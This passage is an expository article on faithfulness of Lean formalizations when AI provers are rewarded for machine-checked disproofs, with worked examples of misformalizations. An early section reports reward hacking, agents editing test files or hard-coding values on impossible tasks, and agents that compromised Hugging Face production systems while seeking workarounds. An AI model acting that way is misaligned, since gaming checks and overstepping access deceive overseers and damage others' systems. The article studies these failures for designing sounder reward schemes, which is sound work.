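# Faithfulness of formal specifications when rewarding machine-checked impossibility

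## What a machine-checked disproof shows and what it assumes

A machine-checked disproof is a proof that a statement is false, written in a language precise enough for a computer program to verify every step. Such disproofs offer a way to reward an AI agent for correctly reporting that a task cannot be done. The agent submits a disproof, and if a program verifies it, the agent receives the reward without any human judgment. But the program checks the disproof only against a formal version of the task. If that version differs from what the task's author meant, the agent is rewarded for a correct proof about the wrong problem.

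### Lean, Mathlib and the kernel

The usual language for this work is Lean, a proof assistant, which is a program where people or models write mathematical statements and proofs for a computer to check. Leonardo de Moura launched it at Microsoft Research in 2013. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Introduction*, the project aimed to combine the trust that a small logical core provides with the convenience of automated tools.

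That core is the kernel, the small trusted program that accepts or rejects finished proofs. In Lean a statement is a type, roughly a specification, and a proof is an object that meets it. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), the paper on Google DeepMind's prover AlphaProof, gives the example of a proof that "P and Q" implies "Q and P", which is a function that takes a pair of proofs and returns them in the opposite order. People rarely write harder proofs by hand in this form. They use tactics, small programs that build the object step by step. The kernel checks the finished object whichever tactics built it, so a buggy tactic does not threaten the soundness of Lean as a whole.

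Most formal statements use definitions from Mathlib, the community's library of formalized mathematics, so the meaning of a statement about prime numbers depends on how Mathlib defines "prime". The Lean community's *Mathlib statistics* lists 107,386 definitions and 220,675 theorems from 588 contributors.

A theorem in Lean has a name, a statement and a proof. An author can write the placeholder `sorry` in place of the proof. Lean then compiles the file with a warning and treats the theorem as unfinished. People usually pose a problem to an AI prover by giving it a statement followed by `sorry` and asking it to replace the `sorry` with a proof.

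Someone has to write that formal statement, because the intended problem, meaning the task as its author meant it, usually exists only in ordinary language. Few people can translate it into Lean, so researchers have models do it, which is called autoformalization. Hubert and colleagues used a version of Google's Gemini to turn about one million problems into some 80 million formal statements, with many different attempts at each problem. Lean rejects a translation that breaks its grammar, but it accepts a well-formed translation of the wrong problem. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) identify this as the error people are most likely to overlook, and to count as a success for the AI, unless a human expert examines the final proof. Here, a misformalization is a statement that compiles but is not faithful, meaning that it does not express the intended problem.

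### Why anyone would pay for impossibility

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its many attempts at a task and making the high-scoring kind more likely. For some tasks a program can compute the score, for instance by running a test suite or a proof checker. AlphaProof uses a simple score, minus one for each tactic, which favors short proofs. In GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, the model answers the same prompt several times. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) describes the algorithm as reinforcing the answers that score above the group's average.

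Such a model might instead be given a task with no solution. ImpossibleBench is a set of programming problems in which one expected value in the test file is wrong, so every correct program fails a test. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes experiments on these problems in which agents were told not to tamper with the tests, and to write ABORT and explain if they could not complete the task. If a developer trained on such problems and rewarded only passing every test, an agent would get zero reward for either writing a correct program or writing ABORT. If every attempt in the group were honest, none would score above the average and the model would learn nothing. Only an attempt that edited the test file or hard-coded the faulty value could score above zero, so training would reinforce that behavior. This is reward hacking, or earning reward in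 a way its designer did not intend.

*Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) uses the same logic as a diagnostic, since any reported success on a task without a valid solution must be a shortcut. It also describes a case in which agents given impossible tasks looked for workarounds and compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, a major AI platform. Even when agents don't cheat, they are bad at stopping when a task can't be done. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) took tasks that agents could solve, removed a tool that every successful run had used, and tested nine models on the altered tasks. The worst model wrongly continued in 73.9% of cases.

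The obvious fix is to reward the agent for honestly reporting that a task is impossible. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns 0 and the bare claim "this is impossible" earns *a*. An agent whose chance of success is *p* expects *p* from trying, so it does better by giving up whenever *p* < *a*, whether the task is impossible or merely hard. *TIAR* (2026) works this out for a scheme that gives +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. The expected reward for trying is then 2*p* − 1, so abstaining is better whenever the model has less than an even chance of being right.

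Bottman and Oblomkov tested a case of this on grade-school math with a small model that was right on 70% of the problems it answered. "I don't know" earned nothing and a wrong answer was penalized, so a heavier penalty made "I don't know" more attractive. By their formula, the break-even penalty was about 2.3 times the reward for a right answer. In both runs with a penalty of about nine, the model ended up answering at most 3% of the test problems.

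A developer can do better by rewarding a model for answering "impossible" only when that is true. *Abstain-R1* (2026) gives the model 0.3 for declining a question known to be unanswerable and another 0.7 if it also correctly explains what is wrong with the question. It penalizes the model for refusing an answerable question. This design is sensible, but someone has to label the questions as answerable or unanswerable beforehand, and a second model has to compare the explanation with a reference. When nobody knows whether a task is possible, there is no such label or reference.

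A certificate removes the need for both. Here a certificate is something the agent hands in along with its verdict, and which a program can check. In Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments an agent that calls a program buggy must supply an input on which the program fails. An agent that says a conclusion does not follow from some rules must list everything that does follow, and a checker confirms that the list is complete and leaves the conclusion out. Giving up produces no such object. For a task with a mathematical statement the natural certificate is a disproof, and the kernel is the checker. (Many everyday impossibilities fall outside this. A missing tool has no disproof unless someone first writes down, formally, what the remaining tools can do.)

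### One task from start to finish

One example is the task "Show that *n*² + *n* + 41 is prime for every natural number *n*," which a human or machine translates into a formal statement.

```lean
theorem task : ∀ n : ℕ, Nat.Prime (n ^ 2 + n + 41) := by
  sorry
```

The agent tries small cases. The formula gives 41, 43 and 47 for *n* = 0, 1 and 2, and its value is prime for every *n* up to 39. At *n* = 40 the value is 1681, which is 41 × 41, so the agent states the negation of the theorem and proves it.

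```lean
theorem task_false : ¬ ∀ n : ℕ, Nat.Prime (n ^ 2 + n + 41) := by
  intro h
  exact absurd (h 40) (by norm_num)
```

The middle line assumes that the claim holds for every *n*. The last line applies that assumption to 40 and uses the tactic `norm_num` to do the arithmetic that contradicts it. The number 40 is the witness, the object that breaks the claim. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) describe the general pattern in *Learning to Disprove*. To refute "for all *x*, P(*x*)", one guesses a particular *x* and then proves that P fails for it. Their example is the claim that all continuous functions are differentiable, which the absolute value function refutes. Some disproofs have no witness. If the task is to find a number or a program with some property, the formal statement is that one exists, so the disproof has to rule out every candidate.

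Lean turns the two tactic lines into a proof object, the kernel accepts it, and the reward program grants the reward. The verdict is right, because nobody can prove that the formula always gives a prime.

Now suppose that the author had written "for every natural number *n* below 40" and the translator dropped "below 40". The formal statement, the witness, the disproof, the kernel's result and the reward would all be the same as before. But the intended statement is true, which can be confirmed by checking forty numbers. Anyone who reads the accepted disproof as "this task is impossible" has reached a false impossibility verdict. Improving the kernel would not help, since it receives identical files in both cases.

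### The inference and its two premises

Written out, the reasoning from a disproof to a verdict goes like this:

- The formal statement is false.
- The formal statement is faithful to the intended problem.
- Therefore the intended problem is impossible.

The kernel checks only that the formal statement is false. Faithfulness has to come from somewhere else.

The distinction is older than AI provers. In *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, Pollack (1997) imagined someone announcing a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and asked what it would take to believe the theorem on that basis. He separated two questions: whether the object really is a derivation in the formal system, and whether what it proves is the theorem in question. Independent checking programs can answer the first question. Similarly, according to *Validating a Lean Proof* in the Lean Language Reference, Lean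 can establish that someone has proved a statement, "but not whether it is the intended statement." Even after the strictest checking procedure in the manual, one of the remaining assumptions is that the statement itself contains no human error.

A disproof of the formal statement F establishes "not F", but the verdict is "not P", where P is the claim in the intended problem. The verdict follows if P implies F, so it still holds when a translation error makes F claim less than P. Even a slight error can invalidate the verdict if it makes F claim more than P, as in the example with the missing "below 40", because F can then be false while P is true.

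The kernel's half of the argument also rests on the assumption that the kernel is correct, which was false in July 2026. On July 25 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about repeatedly halving a number if it is even, or tripling it and adding one if it is odd. Lean accepted the proof, which exploited a bug in the kernel, according to the developers' account that skybrian quoted in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "False", from which any statement follows, and the developers pushed a fix within an hour of his report. According to the release note, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the bug worked even against the strictest checking procedure.

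One defense is to run a second checker that shares no code with the kernel. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) describes one that can verify all of Mathlib and runs only 20% to 50% slower than the original kernel. Another independent checker, nanoda, did not have the July bug, but it had a different one, and Kumar showed that an attacker could exploit it in the same proof.

Still, kernel bugs seem much easier to deal with than unfaithful translations. A kernel bug is in one program, so a single fix repairs it for everyone who upgrades. Faithfulness has to be checked separately for every statement, and nobody is going to read all 80 million machine translations.

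### False, undecidable and merely unproved

A reward for disproofs depends on distinguishing false statements from statements the agent failed to prove, which are easy to confuse. When a statement is false, a disproof may exist and the agent may find it. The kernel can accept a disproof only in that case.

Some statements have neither a proof nor a disproof. The best-known example is the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the standard axioms of set theory, if they are consistent, can neither prove nor refute it. An agent told to prove such a statement from those axioms has an impossible task but cannot produce the disproof that would earn the reward. To show that the task is impossible, it would have to prove a different theorem, about what the axioms can and cannot prove.

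Far more often, the agent runs out of time. AlphaProof's attempts end in a proof, a disproof or a timeout, and its training discards the failed attempts. That is the right way to treat them, since the statement may be true but hard to prove, or false with a counterexample that the search did not reach. Ospanov and colleagues add that a prover can fail because it is weak, or because a bad translation has made the statement harder than the original problem or impossible to prove.

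## How a true problem becomes a false formal statement

A disproof can mislead when a translation error makes the formal statement claim too much, as in the example with the missing "below 40". A proof of such a statement is still good, because it covers the intended problem and more, but a proof can mislead when the formal statement claims too little.

### The transfer rule

Let I be the claim in the intended problem (P in the previous section) and let F be the formal statement. Suppose the kernel accepts a proof of F. Then I is true, provided that F implies I. Now suppose the kernel accepts a disproof, so F is false. Then I is false, provided that I implies F, since a true I would make F true as well. The two certificates therefore need opposite implications:

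- A proof of F settles I if F implies I.
- A disproof of F refutes I if I implies F.

A faithful formal statement implies the original claim and follows from it. A statement that is too strong implies the original claim but does not follow from it, so proving the statement also proves the claim, but disproving it may not disprove the claim. A statement that is too weak follows from the original claim but does not imply it, so disproving the statement also disproves the claim, but proving it may not prove the claim.

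Dropping "below 40" from the claim about *n*² + *n* + 41 made F too strong. If the author had instead meant every *n* and F covered only *n* up to 100, F would be too weak, but the witness 40 would still refute what the author meant. An error can also strengthen the claim in one place and weaken it in another. F may then neither imply I nor follow from it, in which case neither a proof nor a disproof of F would settle I.

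The implication has to come from the meaning of the two statements. A disproof of F cannot supply it, because F can be false whether I is true or false:

| | F is true | F is false |
|---|---|---|
| I is true | A proof of F may exist. "Solved" is the right verdict. | A disproof of F may exist. "Impossible" is a false impossibility verdict. |
| I is false | A proof of F may exist. "Solved" is the wrong verdict. | A disproof of F may exist. "Impossible" is the right verdict. |

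An accepted disproof places the problem in the right-hand column, but the kernel can't determine the row. Even in the bottom right cell, the verdict can be right by luck. Suppose the problem is to show that every odd number above 1 is prime, and the translator leaves out "odd". The agent submits 4 as its witness and concludes that the task is impossible. That conclusion is correct, but only because some odd numbers, such as 9, are not prime, which the disproof doesn't show.

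When only proofs earn a reward, a formal statement that is too strong does no harm beyond some failed proof attempts. When disproofs also earn a reward, an agent can be rewarded for refuting that statement even though the original problem is true. A small translation error is enough to cause this. A claim about every natural number is false if it fails for a single number, so a translation that is correct for every number except zero can be disproved. An agent that starts with small cases will probably find the counterexample quickly.

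### Telling too strong from too weak

Most competition problems have the form "for every *x*, if *x* satisfies the hypotheses, then the conclusion holds". Dropping a hypothesis makes the statement stronger, since the conclusion now has to hold for more objects, and adding one makes it weaker. Changes to the conclusion have the opposite effect, so a translator who drops half of what the problem asks for weakens the statement.

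For problems of the form "find an *x* such that", however, the formal statement is that a suitable *x* exists, and dropping a condition on *x* makes this easier to satisfy. So leaving out a condition can lead to a false impossibility verdict on one problem and an undeserved "solved" on another.

A missing hypothesis usually makes a formal statement stronger than intended and harder to prove. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026), which audited five widely used sets of Lean problems, notes that a missing hypothesis can make a problem false. Elsewhere, though, it groups missing hypotheses with dropped subgoals as omissions that leave a statement weaker than intended and easier to prove. That is right for dropped subgoals but not usually for missing hypotheses.

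Ammanamanchi and colleagues' main example of a missing hypothesis is harmless. It is a linear algebra exercise about a linear map on a finite-dimensional space. The student must find a subspace that meets the map's null space only at zero and whose image is the map's whole range. The Lean version omits "finite-dimensional". The result still holds without that hypothesis, although Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that it need not. Any complement of the null space works, and the axiom of choice, which Mathlib uses freely, guarantees that every subspace has a complement in any dimension. Omitting a hypothesis is dangerous only when the more general statement is false, and here it is true, so nobody can disprove the Lean version.

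### True claims that Lean refutes

Some of the most common errors occur when the translator copies a formula symbol for symbol, but a symbol means something slightly different in Lean.

Subtraction of natural numbers is the standard case. Lean's natural numbers start at zero, so a subtraction that would go below zero returns zero. The Lean reference manual gives 8 − 20 = 0 as an example. Division of natural numbers discards the remainder, so 21 / 5 is 4, and dividing by zero returns zero. In Mathlib, dividing a real number by zero also returns zero, as does taking the square root of a negative real number.

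Lean accepts disproofs of two claims that a schoolteacher would call true: subtracting *b* from *a* and adding it back gives *a*, and a number divided by itself is 1.

```lean
theorem sub_then_add_false : ¬ ∀ a b : ℕ, (a - b) + b = a := by
  intro h
  exact absurd (h 0 1) (by norm_num)

theorem self_ratio_false : ¬ ∀ x : ℝ, x / x = 1 := by
  intro h
  exact absurd (h 0) (by norm_num)
```

The first disproof uses *a* = 0 and *b* = 1. Lean computes 0 − 1 as 0, adds 1 and gets 1 instead of 0. The second uses *x* = 0, where Lean computes 0 / 0 as 0. The teacher assumed that negative numbers were available in the first problem and that *x* was not zero in the second, but neither formula includes the assumption.

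These conventions can also make an impossible task possible. No real number *x* satisfies 1 / *x* = 0, but in Lean *x* = 0 does, so an agent told to find such a number could submit a valid proof that one exists.

Lean's users know that this convention looks strange. In *Division by zero; integrating non-integrable functions*, a discussion on the Lean community's forum, Boldt (2025) asked whether someone might divide by zero deep inside a complicated proof without Lean reporting an error. The replies defended the convention as the least bad option, because a function that accepts only nonzero denominators needs a proof that each denominator is nonzero, even in a simple fraction like 1 / (2/3 + 4/5). Bhavik Mehta added that the convention cannot make Lean accept an incorrect proof. The familiar fake proofs that 1 = 0 still fail, because the theorem they need to cancel a factor requires the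 factor to be nonzero. But he wrote that Lean can accept a correct proof of a dubious statement. A disproof is also a proof, so an agent rewarded for disproofs could be rewarded for correctly disproving a dubious statement.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues' examples of truncated subtraction include a problem from FormalMATH, a set of 5,560 Lean problems. M is the set of numbers *a*² + 1 and N is the set of numbers *b*² − 4*b* + 5, where *a* and *b* are positive whole numbers. The claim is that M is a proper subset of N. In ordinary arithmetic this is true, because *b*² − 4*b* + 5 equals (*b* − 2)² + 1, so N contains 1, 2, 5, 10, 17 and so on, while M contains the same numbers except 1.

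The Lean version declares everything as natural numbers. For *b* = 1, 2 and 3, *b*² − 4*b* is negative in ordinary arithmetic but zero in Lean, so the formula gives 5 each time instead of 2, 1 and 2. Lean's N is therefore 5, 10, 17 and so on. The number 2 is in M but not in N, which refutes the claim, and N is instead a proper subset of M. Making *b* an integer would restore ordinary subtraction and the intended claim.

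This happens to experts too. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes a "somewhat embarrassing episode" with the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which has no sensible value at *s* = 1. Lean functions are easiest to use when they have a value everywhere, so library authors fill such gaps with arbitrary "junk values". Loeffler's first announced statement was that if ζ(*s*) = 0 and *s* is not a negative even integer, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg noticed that it did not exclude *s* = 1.

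The junk value at *s* = 1 resulted from the rule 1 / 0 = 0 in an intermediate step of the definition; nobody had chosen it. If it had been zero, *s* = 1 would have been a zero with real part 1, and so a trivial counterexample to the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis. Loeffler and Stoll calculated the value as ½(γ − log 4π), where γ is the Euler–Mascheroni constant. This is about −0.98, so the statement was safe, but only by luck. Mathlib's version now excludes *s* = 1 explicitly. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026), an audit of a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, reproduces the statement with that condition.

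### Omissions, brackets and trivial cases

Other refutable statements have nothing to do with Lean's arithmetic. Here are three small examples.

| What the author meant | What went wrong | Lean statement | Witness |
|---|---|---|---|
| If *n* is odd, then 8 divides *n*² − 1 | The hypothesis "odd" is missing | `∀ n : ℤ, 8 ∣ n ^ 2 - 1` | *n* = 2 |
| If *a* < *b*, then their average is less than *b* | The brackets around *a* + *b* are missing | `∀ a b : ℝ, a < b → a + b / 2 < b` | *a* = 2, *b* = 3 |
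| Every number has a prime factor | The author silently excluded 1 | `∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p, Nat.Prime p ∧ p ∣ n` | *n* = 1 |

The bracket error is easy to make because a fraction bar groups the terms above it, and that grouping is lost when someone types the formula on one line without adding brackets. Ospanov and colleagues found that missing brackets and calls to the wrong Mathlib function were among the causes of unprovable statements in miniF2F, a set of 488 competition problems.

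The third row of the table is different because the translator left nothing out. A mathematician reading "every number has a prime factor" would know that 1 does not count. Contest problems contain many such unstated exclusions. A 1991 problem from the Asian Pacific Mathematics Olympiad gives 997 points in a plane, colors the midpoint of every pair red, and asks for a proof that there are at least 1,991 red points. An early Lean version in CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems, did not require the points to be distinct. If all 997 points coincide, there is only one red point, and the claim is false.

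That version also had an error in the other direction, which made the target easier to reach. It paired each point with itself, so it counted every original point as its own midpoint and added it to the red points. The corrected version requires the points in each pair to be distinct.

Adding a trivial case such as *n* = 0 to a conclusion can make a true claim false, but adding it to a hypothesis can make the claim vacuously true. Another FormalMATH problem concerns a sequence with a certain property for every positive *n*. The Lean version also requires the property at *n* = 0, where no sequence has it, so its hypotheses contradict each other and the statement is vacuously true.

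### What goes wrong in research problems

*Formal Conjectures* (2026), a paper on a Google DeepMind project that collects mathematical problems in Lean, itemizes such errors. The collection has 7,559 statements, including 1,642 open conjectures. Contributors have fixed 291 misformalizations, which the paper sorts into three levels by where the fault lies, and it divides these levels into six types. At the translation level, the informal text is accurate and explicit, so the fault is the translator's. At the underspecified level, the text is accurate but lacks detail. At the source level, the text differs from what its author intended.

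| Level | Type | What went wrong | Fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Syntactic | Lean reads the notation differently, often because of brackets | 9 (3%) |
| Translation | Semantic | A Lean type or operator behaves unexpectedly | 103 (35%) |
| Translation | Misrepresentation | Wrong quantifier or connective, or a stated hypothesis left out | 140 (48%) |
| Underspecified | Implicit conventions | The text relies on something that experts take for granted | 23 (8%) |
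| Source | Reporting | The problem changed as people repeated it, often through typos | 15 (5%) |
| Source | Mathematical | The original text contains a real error | 1 (0.3%) |

About 87% of the fixes were at the translation level. The largest type of error was ordinary mistranslation, which could happen in any formal language, rather than misuse of Lean's odd conventions. These figures cover only the errors that someone noticed, and the rest may be distributed differently. The maintainers run provers on the collection, so an error that allows a quick proof or disproof is more likely to be noticed than one that leaves a problem about as hard as before.

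You have to look at the code to tell whether a statement became too strong or too weak, because the error type in this table does not show it. The paper's example of a syntactic error comes from a problem in which Paul Erdős asked whether the ratio *f*(*n*) / *n* has an infinite upper limit for a function *f*. A contributor had put one closing bracket too late in the formal statement.

```lean
atTop.limsup (fun n ↦ (f n : EReal) / n = ⊤)   -- before
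atTop.limsup (fun n ↦ (f n : EReal) / n) = ⊤   -- after
```

The symbol ⊤ stands for infinity. The corrected line takes the upper limit of the ratios *f*(*n*) / *n* and compares it with infinity. The faulty line puts the comparison inside the bracket, so it states that *f*(*n*) / *n* is itself infinite for infinitely many *n*. Each ratio is finite, so this is false however fast *f* grows. An agent could therefore have refuted the statement and answered "no" to Erdős's question without learning anything about *f*.

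One semantic error concerns groups of polynomial growth. A group's growth function counts the elements one can write as a product of at most *n* generators, and the group has polynomial growth if this count is at most *C* · *n*^*d* for some constants *C* and *d*.

```lean
∀ n : ℕ, (GrowthFunction S n : ℝ) ≤ C * (n : ℝ) ^ d   -- before
∀ n > 0, (GrowthFunction S n : ℝ) ≤ C * (n : ℝ) ^ d   -- after
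```

When *n* = 0, the left side is 1, because it counts only the identity element, and the right side is 0 unless *d* = 0. The faulty definition therefore forces *d* = 0, so the growth function is bounded by a constant and the group is finite. The effect of this error depends on the theorem that uses the definition. The true claim that the integers have polynomial growth becomes refutable. A theorem beginning "every group of polynomial growth" becomes easier to prove, because it now covers only finite groups.

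The example of an implicit convention comes from a list of problems by the mathematician Ben Green. The problem is whether, for any two sets of whole numbers between 1 and *N* with at least *N*^0.49 elements each, some sum of an element from each set must be composite. Green meant the question for large *N*, as number theorists usually do, but the Lean version covered every *N* from 1 upward. That made the statement refutable, because when *N* = 1, both sets are {1} and the only sum is 2, which is prime. The fix was to require the property only for sufficiently large *N*.

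Misrepresentation, the largest type, includes an Erdős problem that asks whether graphs with certain coloring properties exist for every choice of two parameters. The contributor declared the set of vertices at the top of the file, outside the question, so the formal statement required a suitable graph on every set of vertices. That includes a set with one vertex, where no graph can need four colors, so the answer "yes" can be refuted here too. The fix moved the vertex set inside the question so that the solver can choose it.

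The paper also describes an audit of 100 statements, randomly sampled from outside the open conjectures, that sorted errors by their effect. At least 14 of the statements were unfaithful. Seven had minor changes in meaning but remained valid problems at least as hard as the originals, four were unprovable, and three were weaker than intended. AlphaProof disproved none of the 100 in ten runs at each of two search budgets. So an unfaithful statement, even an unprovable one, leads to a false impossibility verdict only if the agent can find a disproof.

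*FormalRx* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) offers a finer classification with 28 types, developed from about 2,000 mismatched pairs of informal and formal statements. Its three main groups are errors in the mathematical content, errors in the conditions under which a claim holds, and errors that come from how Lean evaluates an expression. One part of the scheme covers statements that are too strong or too weak, but most of the types describe causes, such as a missing constraint on a variable or a wrong operator, that can have either effect. To know which disproofs to distrust, a developer using either classification would also need to label whether each error makes the statement too strong or too weak.

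### When the source text is wrong

If a problem's text differs from what its author meant, even a perfect translation of the text formalizes the wrong problem. A disproof then refutes the problem as written and may leave the intended one unresolved.

Another Erdős problem shows how one missing phrase can do this. A graph's chromatic number is the smallest number of colors its vertices need for every edge to join two different colors. The question is whether a graph can have ℵ₂ vertices and chromatic number ℵ₂ while each of its subgraphs on ℵ₁ vertices has chromatic number at most ℵ₀. (ℵ₀, ℵ₁ and ℵ₂ are successively larger infinite sizes.) A 1968 paper by Erdős and András Hajnal includes the words "at most", but a 1969 paper by Erdős omits them.

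Without those words the answer is trivially "no", because deleting all the edges between any ℵ₁ of the vertices leaves a subgraph on those vertices with chromatic number 1, not ℵ₀. Commenters on the Erdős problems website noticed this. Requiring subgraphs to keep all their edges doesn't fix the wording, since AlphaProof found a trivial solution to that version as well. A disproof of the 1969 statement is therefore correct but doesn't help answer the 1968 question.

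Sometimes several conditions are missing. Another Erdős question is whether, for a polynomial *f* of degree *k*, infinitely many values *f*(*n*) are free of (*k* − 2)th powers of primes. *Formal Conjectures* reports that attempts to formalize it showed that it needed more hypotheses, including that no prime's (*k* − 2)th power divides every value of *f*. A polynomial that violates this condition is a counterexample to the original wording, but number theorists would consider it irrelevant to the intended question.

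Source errors can also make a problem too easy. In Erdős Problem 728, the solver must find whole numbers *a*, *b* and *n*, with *a* and *b* both larger than ε*n*, such that *a*!*b*! divides *n*!(*a* + *b* − *n*)! and *a* + *b* exceeds *n* + *C* log *n*. If ε is below 1, the solver can set *b* = *n*. The divisibility condition then becomes "*a*!*n*! divides *n*!*a*!", which is always true, and any large enough *a* satisfies the rest. The original text lacked an upper limit on *a* + *b* that would rule this out. The written problem is therefore weaker than the intended one, and a solver could wrongly get credit for solving the intended one.

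*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes how an AI system proved one version of the problem, though it was unclear whether Erdős had meant that version. Participants in an online forum then identified the version they took to be the real problem. On January 5, 2026, a user named Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro to extend the argument to that version, and the result settled the problem.

Textbook material has errors of this sort too. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found one in ProverBench, a set of 325 problems. The text gives the general solution of *x*² + *y*² − 1 = 4*xy* as *x* + *u*√3 = (2 + √3)^*n*, where *u* = *y* − 2*x*. The correct formula is *u* + *x*√3 = (2 + √3)^*n*. For instance, *x* = 1 and *y* = 4 solve the equation and give *u* = 2. Then *u* + *x*√3 is 2 + √3, as required, but *x* + *u*√3 is 1 + 2√3, which is not a power of 2 + √3.

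A faithful translation of this text would be false. Disproving it would be useful because it would expose a mistake in the book, but it would not show that the equation has no general solution of this form. The actual Lean version also fails to connect *u* to *y* − 2*x* and wrongly requires the formula to hold for every *n* instead of some *n*. An agent could therefore refute it without coming across the swapped variables.

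In all these cases there is a text to compare with a later correction, but for some of Erdős's problems it is hard to say what the intended problem was. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), he sometimes stated problems ambiguously, and Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős Problems website, had to work out the most sensible version of each. *Formal Conjectures* encourages contributors to formalize several readings of the same informal claim. A disproof of one reading refutes another only if the other reading implies the first.

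## Stating the negation and checking its proof

An agent that reports a task as impossible has to prove that the formal statement F is false. A person or a program has to write the negation of F as a formal statement too. If the negation is written incorrectly, the agent can wrongly report the task as impossible even when F is faithful.

### Right and wrong negations

Problems usually have the form "for every *x*, if H(*x*) then C(*x*)", where H stands for the hypotheses and C for the conclusion. A counterexample must satisfy H and fail C, because the statement doesn't apply to an *x* that fails H. The negation is therefore "some *x* satisfies H and fails C".

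The safest way to write the negation in Lean is to put ¬, the symbol for "not", in front of the whole of F, as in the disproof of the claim about *n*² + *n* + 41. Authors usually list the hypotheses before a colon and the conclusion after it, so they may be tempted to insert ¬ just after the colon, which would negate only the conclusion.

```lean
theorem claim (n : ℕ) (h : Nat.Prime n) : Odd n := by sorry
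theorem wrong_target (n : ℕ) (h : Nat.Prime n) : ¬ Odd n := by sorry
theorem right_target : ¬ ∀ n : ℕ, Nat.Prime n → Odd n := by sorry
```

The claim that every prime is odd is false because 2 is an even prime, and that witness is enough to prove `right_target`. But `wrong_target` states that no prime is odd, which is false because 3 is an odd prime. An agent that correctly found 2 could not earn the reward if it had to prove `wrong_target`. In general, "for every *x*, if H(*x*) then not C(*x*)" is too strong, because it requires C to fail for every *x* that satisfies H, while a disproof needs only one such *x*.

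The same target becomes far too easy when the hypotheses contradict each other.

```lean
theorem task : ∀ n : ℕ, n < 5 ∧ 7 < n → Even n := by
  intro n h
  exfalso
  omega

theorem supposed_negation : ∀ n : ℕ, n < 5 ∧ 7 < n → ¬ Even n := by
  intro n h
  exfalso
  omega
```

No number is both below 5 and above 7, so both theorems are vacuous and the kernel rightly accepts both proofs. An agent could collect a reward for solving this task or for showing that it is impossible, whichever reward was larger. With the correct negation, the agent could prove impossibility only by producing a number below 5 and above 7, which it cannot do. Developers can also search for contradictory hypotheses automatically, but the correct negation prevents this error without any search.

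Another wrong target is "some *x* such that, if H(*x*), then not C(*x*)". It looks similar to the correct negation, but any *x* that fails H satisfies it. An agent given this target could therefore "disprove" the true claim that every prime above 2 is odd by supplying any number that is not a prime above 2.

| Target | What it states for this claim | Can an agent prove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Some *x* has H(*x*) and not C(*x*) | Some prime above 2 is not odd | No |
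| For every *x*, H(*x*) implies not C(*x*) | No prime above 2 is odd | No, because 3 is odd |
| Some *x* is such that H(*x*) implies not C(*x*) | Some number is not odd if it is a prime above 2 | Yes, with 4, which is not prime |
| Some *x* has H(*x*) and C(*x*) | Some prime above 2 is odd | Yes, with 3 |

Almost every theorem has hypotheses that some object fails, so an agent given the target "some *x*, H(*x*) implies not C(*x*)" could "disprove" nearly any true theorem. This seems much worse than a target that is too strong, where the agent usually just misses some rewards it deserved.

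### The corrected target in *Learning to Disprove*

The last target in the table leaves the conclusion unchanged. Li and colleagues made this mistake in the worked example of their paper on training models to find counterexamples, and corrected it in a later version. They generate practice problems by removing a hypothesis from a proved theorem and asking for an object that shows why the theorem needed it.

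Their example is about a sequence of integers in which every term from the fifth onward follows the rule *x*(*n*) = *x*(*n* − 1) − *x*(*n* − 2) + *x*(*n* − 3) − *x*(*n* − 4). The tenth, eleventh and twelfth terms are −267, 211 and 375. The original theorem also assumes that *x*(13) is not 420, and concludes that *x*(14) is not 523. The rule makes *x*(14) equal to *x*(13) + 103, so the conclusion follows directly from that assumption. Without it, the theorem is false, and a sequence with *x*(14) = 523 is a counterexample.

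In the first version of the paper, from March 19, 2026, the task was to find a sequence with *x*(14) ≠ 523. The answer presented as correct starts 211, 375, −103, 0 and has *x*(14) = 0. This sequence satisfies the theorem's conclusion, so it does not refute the theorem.

The version of October 14, 2026 changes the target to *x*(14) = 523. It labels the earlier target incorrect and notes that the old sequence is not a counterexample to the intended claim. It also adds an auxiliary target, *x*(13) = 420, which is the negation of the removed hypothesis. The old sequence fails this target too, because its thirteenth term is −103. A sequence that starts 211, 375, 420, 523 meets both corrected targets.

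The change makes the problem much harder to solve by accident. Under the rule, *x*(14) is always −*x*(9), so the old target allowed every value of *x*(9) except −523, and the new one allows only −523. Li and colleagues report that their trained model solved 49.8% of held-out practice problems in one attempt each. If those problems had the same form as the old example, that figure measures how well the model finds objects that agree with a theorem rather than how well it refutes one.

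The paper also includes a failed attempt at the old target, in which the model replaced the proposed sequence with one that breaks the rule at *n* = 10. The kernel can detect that error because the sequence does not satisfy the formal statement, but it can't detect the missing negation because the old target is a legitimate mathematical statement.

### Refuting one answer

Many problems ask for a value, such as "Find the largest prime below 100." Such a problem is not true or false, so a translator often inserts the answer (here, 97) and asks for a proof that it is right. If the translator had inserted 91, an agent could refute the formal statement by showing that 91 is 7 × 13. This would show that 91 is the wrong answer, but the problem would still have a solution.

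"Find the largest prime", without the limit, really is impossible, and showing this takes a different kind of statement.

```lean
-- 91 is the wrong answer
theorem not_91 :
    ¬ IsGreatest {p : ℕ | Nat.Prime p ∧ p < 100} 91 := by sorry

-- no answer exists
theorem no_largest_prime :
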